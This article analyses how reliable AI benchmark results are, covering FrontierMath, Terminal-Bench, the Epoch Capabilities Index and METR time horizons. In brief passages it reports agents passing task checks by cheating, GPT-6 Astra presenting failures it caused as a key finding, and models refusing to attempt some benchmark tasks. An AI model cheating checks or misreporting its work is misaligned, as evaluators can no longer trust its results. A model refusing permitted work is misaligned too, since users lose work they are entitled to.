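The ranking of models with close scores is just as uncertain. GPT-5.4 Pro led GPT-5.2 Pro by three problems on the old version, and the new version changed or removed 19 problems. A chart that joins old and new scores with one line mixes improvements in the models with corrections to the test.

The errors also cast doubt on an earlier reading of the test. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its publications. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* treated such results as a sign of what models could then do. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 had added only one problem that no other run had solved. The figures appear to describe Tiers 1–3, where the audit later found faults in 43% of problems. If no faulty problem could be marked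 correct, models had already solved practically every sound one. This probably overstates their success, since some faulty problems may still have had the right answer in the key. But repeated runs stop producing new successes whether the remaining problems are too hard or their answers are wrong, and the scores alone don't show which is the case.

Some problems are correct but easier than their authors intended. On one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Models also solved two other problems by Jay Pantone, who noted that both solutions used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Such shortcuts can favour models with particular tools. In the October 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, which Epoch attributes to its being the only model that could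 search the web.

### What OpenAI has seen

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

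For the old version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237. For Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch holds out the other 20. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could benefit from them in ways other developers can't, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

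The 20 held-out problems are meant to reveal any such advantage. Epoch has published three OpenAI models' scores on these problems and on the rest. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, which compares the success rates on the two sets.

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 0.25 |
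| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 0.07 |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the comparison had too few problems to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of a difference between 28 problems and 20 others is about 15 points, and the minimum detectable gap is 41 points. If access had raised a model's success rate on the 28 problems by 10 points, the test would have detected it about 10% of the time. A 20-point increase on those problems would add 12 points to the overall Tier 4 score, enough to change which model leads, but the test would miss it more than 70% of the time.

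The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. GPT-5.2 Pro's p-value of 0.03 suggests they may not be, since having seen a problem should not make a model worse at it. If the held-out problems were 40 points easier, a model that gained 10 points from access would still score 30 points lower on the problems OpenAI has, much like GPT-5.4 Pro's results. The three models are also not independent checks, because they all took the same 48 problems.

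A better check would use another company's model as a control and compare OpenAI's lead over it on the 28 problems with its lead on the 20 held-out problems. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets would largely cancel out, but with one run per model and typical correlations, the standard error would still be about 15 points. Ranking models on the held-out problems alone would remove the bias, but with only 20 problems, a gap must be about 31 points or more to be reliably detectable.

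GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 41 problems on the corrected version. At least 13 of the original held-out problems survived the removals, so if Epoch has kept them private, Astra solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never seen. Astra may have had some help on the others, but its score evidently didn't depend much on it.

### The same model on a bigger machine

An agent taking Terminal-Bench works inside a container, an isolated part of a server with its own limits on memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds those limits, the system may shut the container down, and the task counts as a failure.

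Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and shut down any container that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above it.

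Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports tests of the same Claude model, agent software and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Container errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

Scores didn't change significantly up to three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed were already heading for a wrong solution. Beyond that point, scores rose faster than errors fell, because agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01), or about five of the 89 tasks.

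If two different models each ran once, a 6-point gap between them would be far too small for a test of this size to detect reliably. But here the same model attempted the same tasks in every setting.

Anthropic calls the effect noise, but for anyone who always uses the same machines it is a bias that more runs won't remove. Much of the bias cancels if every model on a leaderboard runs on the same machines, but some will remain because models work differently. On a task about fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. The limit therefore favours models that write the mathematics from scratch, which takes less memory. A more generous limit lets both approaches succeed.

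The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure this.

Failed connections cause a similar bias when evaluators test a model over the internet. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the old Tier 4. Evaluators marked three of the 48 problems wrong because at least ten retries had failed. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%. Grok 4 scored 2%, and eight of its 48 problems had connection errors.

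Anthropic recommends treating leads below 3 points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched the settings. This is sensible advice about hardware, but a 3-point lead on 66 tasks is unconvincing even when the hardware matches. Anthropic also says simple confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model scoring near 50% would need about 27 runs to narrow its 95% interval to 2 points either side, even if every attempt counted as an independent problem. Five runs would give nearly 5 points either side.

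Published tables often disagree by this much. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 57.9% to 55.8%. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard, it leads by 58.2% to 57.9%, a difference of one attempt in 330. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% in OpenAI's table and 40.0% in Snorkel's, a difference of about nine tasks out of 70. Different settings or versions of the test may explain these disagreements, but a reader who sees only one table has no reason to suspect a problem.

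### Repairing Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench team has revised its test twice in 2026. For version 2.1, released in May, it changed 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports the largest gains on tasks where failures had come from unclear instructions, mismatched resources or "drift", meaning gradual changes in outside software that a task depends on. Several tasks that had looked too hard for any model turned out to be solvable, and no task remained unsolved.

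The repairs affected some scores more than others. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 pairings of a model with an agent program on the old and new versions. Most improved, and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points. Because that gain is the largest of 14, random variation between runs probably contributed to it. Gains that differ by several points between models can still easily reorder a leaderboard.

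Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August, was partly a response to Anthropic's experiment. The team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then looked for limits that would not affect the scores. It also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach. The set-up still has some effect. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of output tokens, and the team had not switched on a setting that might have helped.

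The team removed eight tasks from version 3.0: two that current models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two whose solutions had become public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Snorkel AI reports that 20 of the remaining tasks were revised, while the team reported 19 in its announcement.

| Test before revision | Problems | Corrected or revised | Removed | Share affected |
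|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 28 | 0 | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | 20 | 8 | 38% |

These shares are not all error rates, because a task can be removed or revised without being wrong. Larger tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software problems, are broken.

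Two leading models switched places between versions 3.0 and 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.6% to 34.1% on version 3.0, but Fable 5 led by 44.5% to 37.3% on version 4.0. If the scores on both versions were equally noisy, this swing of nearly 8 points in the gap between the models is about two standard errors of run noise, so luck may explain some of it. The removal and repair of tasks could easily explain the rest. For example, dropping two tasks that one model always solves and the other always refuses would change the gap by almost 3 points.

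Which version ranks the models more fairly depends partly on the ranking's purpose. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and broken tasks, so it better measures what the models can do. A company whose work resembles the refused tasks would want to know about the refusals.

### When models solve everything

By the time Epoch corrected Tier 4, the best models could solve nearly all of its problems. The scores on the new version in OpenAI's September 2026 table correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. The table below adds the exact p-value for GPT-6 Astra's lead over each model. Each p-value depends on whether that model solved the one problem Astra missed.

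| Model | Score | Problems solved | p-value if it also missed Astra's problem | p-value if it solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | – | – |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Astra is clearly better than Opus 5 on this kind of problem, but its lead over the two Fable models isn't statistically significant. Even a perfect score would put a model only five problems ahead of them, too few for significance in a single run. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, which slightly favours models tested at more settings.

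Epoch AI now considers FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the tier's last unsolved problem. Every problem has so far been solved at least once, but no model in OpenAI's table solved all of them.

Evaluators can respond to saturation by removing solved tasks or by replacing the whole test. The Terminal-Bench team calls a task saturated when every current model, including the smaller ones in each family, solves it in all five attempts. Removing such a task lowers those models' scores but doesn't change their order, because they all solved it every time. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had always solved the two saturated tasks in version 3.0, removing those tasks would have lowered each model's score by nearly two points.

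The gaps between models also grow slightly, because each remaining task counts for more. The number of discordant tasks stays the same, and so does the p-value. A leaderboard can therefore look more spread out after a clean-up without giving any more evidence of which model is better.

The team numbers versions of the test to show whether old scores can be compared with new ones. A change in the first digit means that evaluators must run the models again, a change in the second that they need only re-mark old answers, and a change in the third that old results still stand. Comparing an old model's score on version 3.0 with a new model's score on 4.0 would mix differences between the models with differences between the tests. Fable 5 scored 10 points higher on 4.0 than on 3.0, although the model hadn't changed.

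Selecting tasks because a particular model fails them is riskier than removing tasks that every model solves. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. The designers run A once and keep only the tasks it fails. B will solve about 25% of those tasks. On a second run, A will solve none of them if its answers never change, or about 20% if run noise accounts for 40% of the variance in its results. A therefore appears 5 to 25 points worse than B because the designers used it as the filter. Adding more tasks selected in the same way would make this false difference look more certain.

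Designers can reduce the problem by filtering with several companies' models, or by choosing tasks without looking at any model's results. This is difficult with unsolved mathematics. FrontierMath Erdős includes only conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and Epoch AI notes that on 1 August OpenAI had announced AI-generated results on ten problems, several of them posed by Erdős. Any conjecture that an OpenAI model had settled was no longer eligible, so the selection works against the developers whose models had had the most success with such problems. GPT-6 Astra was still the only one of the five models to solve any.

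## Statistical models that pool many small benchmarks

A single test of 41 problems can reliably detect only large gaps between models, but frontier models take dozens of tests, which together contain thousands of problems. An evaluator can't rank models by adding up their correct answers, because the tests differ in difficulty and few models take all of them. A model that took only hard tests would look worse than a weaker model that took only easy ones.

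Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford text, presents this approach as an example for AI testing to follow.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The theory's basic equation gives the chance that a model solves a problem:

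P(success) = logistic(a(θ − b))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. The model's ability is θ (theta), and the problem's difficulty on the same scale is b, so a model has a 50% chance of solving the problem when its ability equals the difficulty. The problem's discrimination, a, sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2.

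Suppose one model has an ability of 0, another has an ability of 1, and a is 1 for every problem. On a problem with a difficulty of 0.5, their chances of solving it are 38% and 62%. On a much easier problem, with a difficulty of −4, their chances are 98.2% and 99.3%. Telling the two models apart with 80% power would take about 60 problems with a difficulty of 0.5, or about 1,500 with a difficulty of −4.

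A problem's information is its contribution to the precision of a model's ability estimate. It equals a² × P × (1 − P), where a is how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones and P is the model's probability of solving it. For a given a, information is largest when P is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the problems.

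| Ability minus difficulty (a = 1) | Chance of success | Information | Problems needed to match one at even odds | Standard error of ability from 30 such problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 14 | 1.37 |

Problems of middling difficulty for a given model are the most useful. Those that are far too hard contribute as little as those that are far too easy, so a good test for last year's models may be nearly useless for this year's. A problem's usefulness also depends on its discrimination, which is about zero if the answer key is wrong, because greater ability doesn't help a model match the key.

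Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so software estimates them together from a record of which models solved which problems. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, the software can use B's results to compare A with C.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI applies the same equation to whole benchmarks, combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

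Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which does the work of discrimination:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 index points. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

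Epoch AI fits its statistical model to benchmark scores alone, without assuming how capability depends on an AI model's release date, developer or computing power. A Bayesian fit finds the combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have produced the scores. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so a small test whose scores often stray from its curve has less influence. Problems that are unusually hard for every AI model mostly raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty, much as a paired comparison cancels difficulty that both models share.

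A model's index score is the average of its plausible capability values. Epoch AI gives a 90% credible interval around each score, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. To qualify, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after Epoch AI adjusts the scores to make them comparable. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

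The equation gives a rough idea of how small a lead the index can detect. Suppose scores differ from a benchmark's curve by about 10 percentage points, close to Epoch AI's starting guess, and a model's capability is near the benchmark's difficulty. An error of that size would move the capability estimate by about two index points if the curve were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and by about five if it were as shallow as WeirdML's. If two models were each scored on ten such benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between their capability estimates would be roughly 0.9 to 2.2 index points. With the minimum of four benchmarks, it would be roughly 1.3 to 3.5.

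In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By this estimate, a one-point lead means very little, and a three-point lead may or may not be significant. The best models also score near 100% on many older benchmarks, which makes their positions less certain than the estimate suggests.

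### Where AIME stops separating models

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, 2026) studies patterns in how models combine ideas when they reason. Its appendix lists 48 open-weight models, with each model's index score and its result on the 30 AIME 2026 problems.

| AIME problems solved | Number of models | Range of index scores | Average index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 8 | 147.4–155.3 | 151.2 |
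| 28 | 11 | 143.3–157.4 | 149.3 |
| 27 | 12 | 139.9–148.0 | 143.9 |
| 26 or fewer | 17 | 136.2–155.6 | 144.0 |

Nearly two thirds of the models solved 27, 28 or 29 problems, but their index scores span 17.5 points, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which solved 28 problems, has the highest index score in this group, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which solved 27, has the lowest. Epoch AI's curves imply that Kimi K3 would score about 93% on ARC-AGI and 72% on WeirdML, while gpt-oss-120b would score about 24% and 39%. The index can separate the two models because it includes tests on which at least one of them is far from a perfect score.

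AIME still carries some information about the top-scoring models. Those that solved 29 problems average seven index points higher than those that solved 27. But that pattern appears only across 20 models, and a two-problem lead between any two of them is far from statistically significant. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both solved 28 problems and are more than 12 index points apart.

The two measures also disagree in ways that chance can't explain. DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b have the same index score, 139.9, but DeepSeek-V3.1 solved nine AIME problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 27. GLM-5.3 has the second-highest index score on the list, 155.6, but solved only 23. Kapulkin and Kershaw were collecting reasoning to analyse, so their settings may not have suited every model. Some models may also be much worse at contest mathematics than at the other things the index covers.

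### A plain average

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Coding Agent Index, averaging the scores on Terminal-Bench (66 tasks) and two other benchmarks (132 and 124 tasks). Because each benchmark has equal weight regardless of size, the 322 tasks give about as much precision as 290 equally weighted tasks. Under the usual assumptions, with one attempt per task, the minimum detectable gap falls from 17 points on Terminal-Bench alone to about 8 on the index.

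Readers can check an average with a calculator, which they can't do with a Bayesian fit. But a model needs a score on every component to get an average, and the scale shifts whenever a component changes. Artificial Analysis went through eight versions of its index between May and November 2026. In September it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0. Fable 5 scored nearly 39 points lower on the new version on the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboards, so the swap would lower Fable 5's average by about 13 points even though the model hadn't changed. In the ECI, version 4.0 would be one more benchmark with a higher difficulty.

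A plain average also gives a saturated test full weight. If two models tie at 99% on one of three tests and one leads by six points on each of the others, their averages differ by four points. In the ECI, a test's weight depends on the model being scored. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would provide about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model at 145 points. For a model at 166, whose expected ARC-AGI score is 99%, WeirdML would provide about one and a half times as much as ARC-AGI.

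### A hundred questions chosen from thousands

Item response theory can also shorten a test. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo and colleagues started with hundreds of models' answers to every question in several large benchmarks. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, kept one representative from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. With 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, they could estimate a model's full score to within about two percentage points on average, whereas 100 randomly chosen questions would typically be off by about four.

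This method relies on records of how hundreds of models did on the whole of the large test, which show which questions can stand in for the rest. A new test has no such records, so the result doesn't mean that it needs only 40 well-chosen problems. Early results on a new test may also provide little information. Four of the first five models solved nothing on FrontierMath Erdős, and a problem that every model has failed could be slightly too hard or far too hard. Even when the records exist, a selected subset estimates a model's score on one particular large test, and problem-sampling noise remains for claims about anything wider.

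Methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from a small subset of questions are least accurate for the models that people most want to rank. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). Taking a random sample of questions and fitting a regression to the older models' results did better than most of the elaborate methods. All of the existing methods worked best for models similar to those already tested. When a new model was better than all the old ones, as a new frontier model usually is, their accuracy fell sharply and none consistently beat the plain average on a random sample.

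### One ability or several

The ECI rates every model on a single scale, which assumes that the benchmarks mostly measure one general ability. This is a reasonable approximation when comparing models released far apart, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. It is much less reliable for two leading models from the same month.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and including more software engineering tests could reverse it. Narrower versions of the index also use less data. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores on the cybersecurity version come from only a few tests.

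*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds more dimensions, fitting four abilities for each test-taker and including human results. Some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The case for several dimensions is therefore strongest when comparing people with AI models, but the article also cites an Epoch AI analysis that found more than one dimension among AI models alone. Estimating more abilities from the same scores makes each estimate less certain.

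Pooling also assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent. A developer that trains its models heavily on contest mathematics will raise their scores on every such contest, and an evaluator's faulty software can lower one model's scores on several benchmarks. If the errors on every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.2, all 41 together would be only as precise as four or five independent ones, and adding more could never raise that equivalent number above five. Epoch AI's published equations have no term for shared errors, so such errors would make its credible intervals too narrow.

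Equal gaps on the index do not necessarily represent equal differences in capability, because the spacing comes from the choice of equation. *General capability*, a critical essay, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI partly addresses this with a chart that converts an index score into expected scores on each benchmark, which are easier to interpret than index points.

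Index scores also change when the data change. Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart report 169 and 166. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, describes the work as an early attempt and calls for better ways to ensure that different models' scores are comparable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that smaller models have patchier results because Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models.

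### A trial on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has compared the index with a test in which models do its employees' work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of marking criteria that the work met, and treats only 100% as good enough to hand the task over to a model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

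Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although they hold the top two places on the ECI and are nearly tied. (Fable 5.2 has a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.)

Sampling error could explain much of this disagreement if the November round was about as small as October's. With 11 tasks, a 17-point lead is significant only if the standard deviation of the gap between the two models across tasks is less than about 25 points. Standard deviations of 20 and 30 points are both plausible for such varied work, and would give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.09 respectively. Tasks in the same area probably resemble each other, and treating the five areas as the independent units would lower the limit from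 25 points to about 14.

The number of marking criteria is much larger than the number of tasks, but it is the wrong sample size to use because one mistake can affect several criteria. In an October task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A second attempt at the task might have avoided the low token limit, and therefore the missing answers and the mistaken finding.

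If the trial behaved like a benchmark with a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a gap from 65% to 82% would correspond to a difference of 4 to 11 index points. The index also has sampling error, so two models that appear tied on it could truly differ by about 4 points.

The models may also differ in ways that the index does not measure. Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to mark, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgment. Fable gained eight index points between the October and November versions and 17 points in the trial, about what those slopes would predict. Astra gained around five index points, for which the same slopes would predict a trial gain of 8 to 19 points, but it gained nothing in the trial. That comparison assumes the tasks and marking stayed the same.

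A larger trial, with roughly 20 to 25 tasks, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true 17-point gap if the task-to-task standard deviation is between 25 and 30 points.

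## Time-horizon measurements: a trend resting on few long tasks

Epoch AI's index has no natural unit, which makes a three-point lead hard to picture. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows exponential growth since 2019 and is among the best-known evidence of how fast AI is advancing. The chart's most recent points depend on a few dozen long tasks.

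### From human hours to a horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks under time pressure, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say each task usually has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

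The AI model then makes six independent attempts at each task, though a METR note from March 2026 gives eight as typical. Reviewers look for attempts that passed the check by cheating and correct the scores of any they find.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is a task's length in human time, the model's chance of solving it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β to the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation is the one used in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR also groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives each task less weight the larger its family, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

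METR gets its 95% intervals from a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval therefore accounts for both problem-sampling noise and run noise, unlike the margins on some leaderboards.

In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Figures in the same note imply that the model's chance of success falls to 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes, which makes the slope β roughly 0.6. The table shows the fitted curve's predictions and how much each task would add to the precision of the horizon estimate if the slope were already known.

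| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 | Information, compared with a task at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 61% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 93% |

As on other tests, the most informative tasks are those the model has an even chance of solving, which here are tasks with lengths near the model's 50% time horizon.

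METR has to estimate the slope as well, which requires tasks on both sides of the 50% crossing. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and even at that length Opus 4.6's predicted chance of success is 37%. Most of the data are on the easy side, so the fit has to extend a pattern from short tasks to long ones. As a result, failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the added successes made the curve steeper and moved the 50% crossing to a shorter task length.

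### How few the long tasks are

The suite behind the original 2025 trend had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but people had completed only five of these under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

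A horizon estimated from so few tasks is imprecise because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On the curve for Opus 4.6, doubling task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. An error of 10 percentage points in the success rate near 50% can therefore change the horizon by a factor of two.

According to METR's page, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon on the original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which falls within that range. When success varies this much among tasks of similar length, a success rate measured from six attempts at each of 14 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Most of that error comes from which tasks are in the suite, so more attempts per task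 would barely reduce it.

The published intervals are about as wide as this suggests. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a later METR note, one of the method's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On the larger suite, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new interval is 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. Under the square-root rule, the increase in long tasks alone would narrow it by a third.

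The gain lasted one model generation. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

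On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The upper ends of the confidence intervals for such measurements depend on the assumed shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks.

Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model that truly succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of the 300, and a few faulty tasks could double the number of failures. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

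### Gaming the chart

In the 2025 critique *How to game the METR plot*, LessWrong forum user shash42 counts only 14 tasks in METR's data that are between one and four hours long. These tasks mattered most that year because frontier models' horizons fell in the same range. The tasks' topics are public, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. In the critique, shash42 also argues that a horizon may add little information beyond a plain accuracy score.

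If a model went from always failing two of 14 tasks to always solving them, its success rate on the 14 would rise by 14 percentage points. If those tasks alone determined the crossing, and the slope were like that of Opus 4.6, the model's horizon would grow about 2.6 times. The other tasks in the fit dilute the effect, but the example shows that a small improvement in ability could produce a large gain in the horizon.

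METR has tested part of this concern by recalculating models' horizons without the public tasks. These make up about 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 and include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. If developers had generally trained on the public tasks, more horizons should have fallen.

Opus 4.6 was the exception, as its horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the model did far better than its predecessor on four problems.

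| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Speeding up a model that writes Rust code | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results from a small scaling experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

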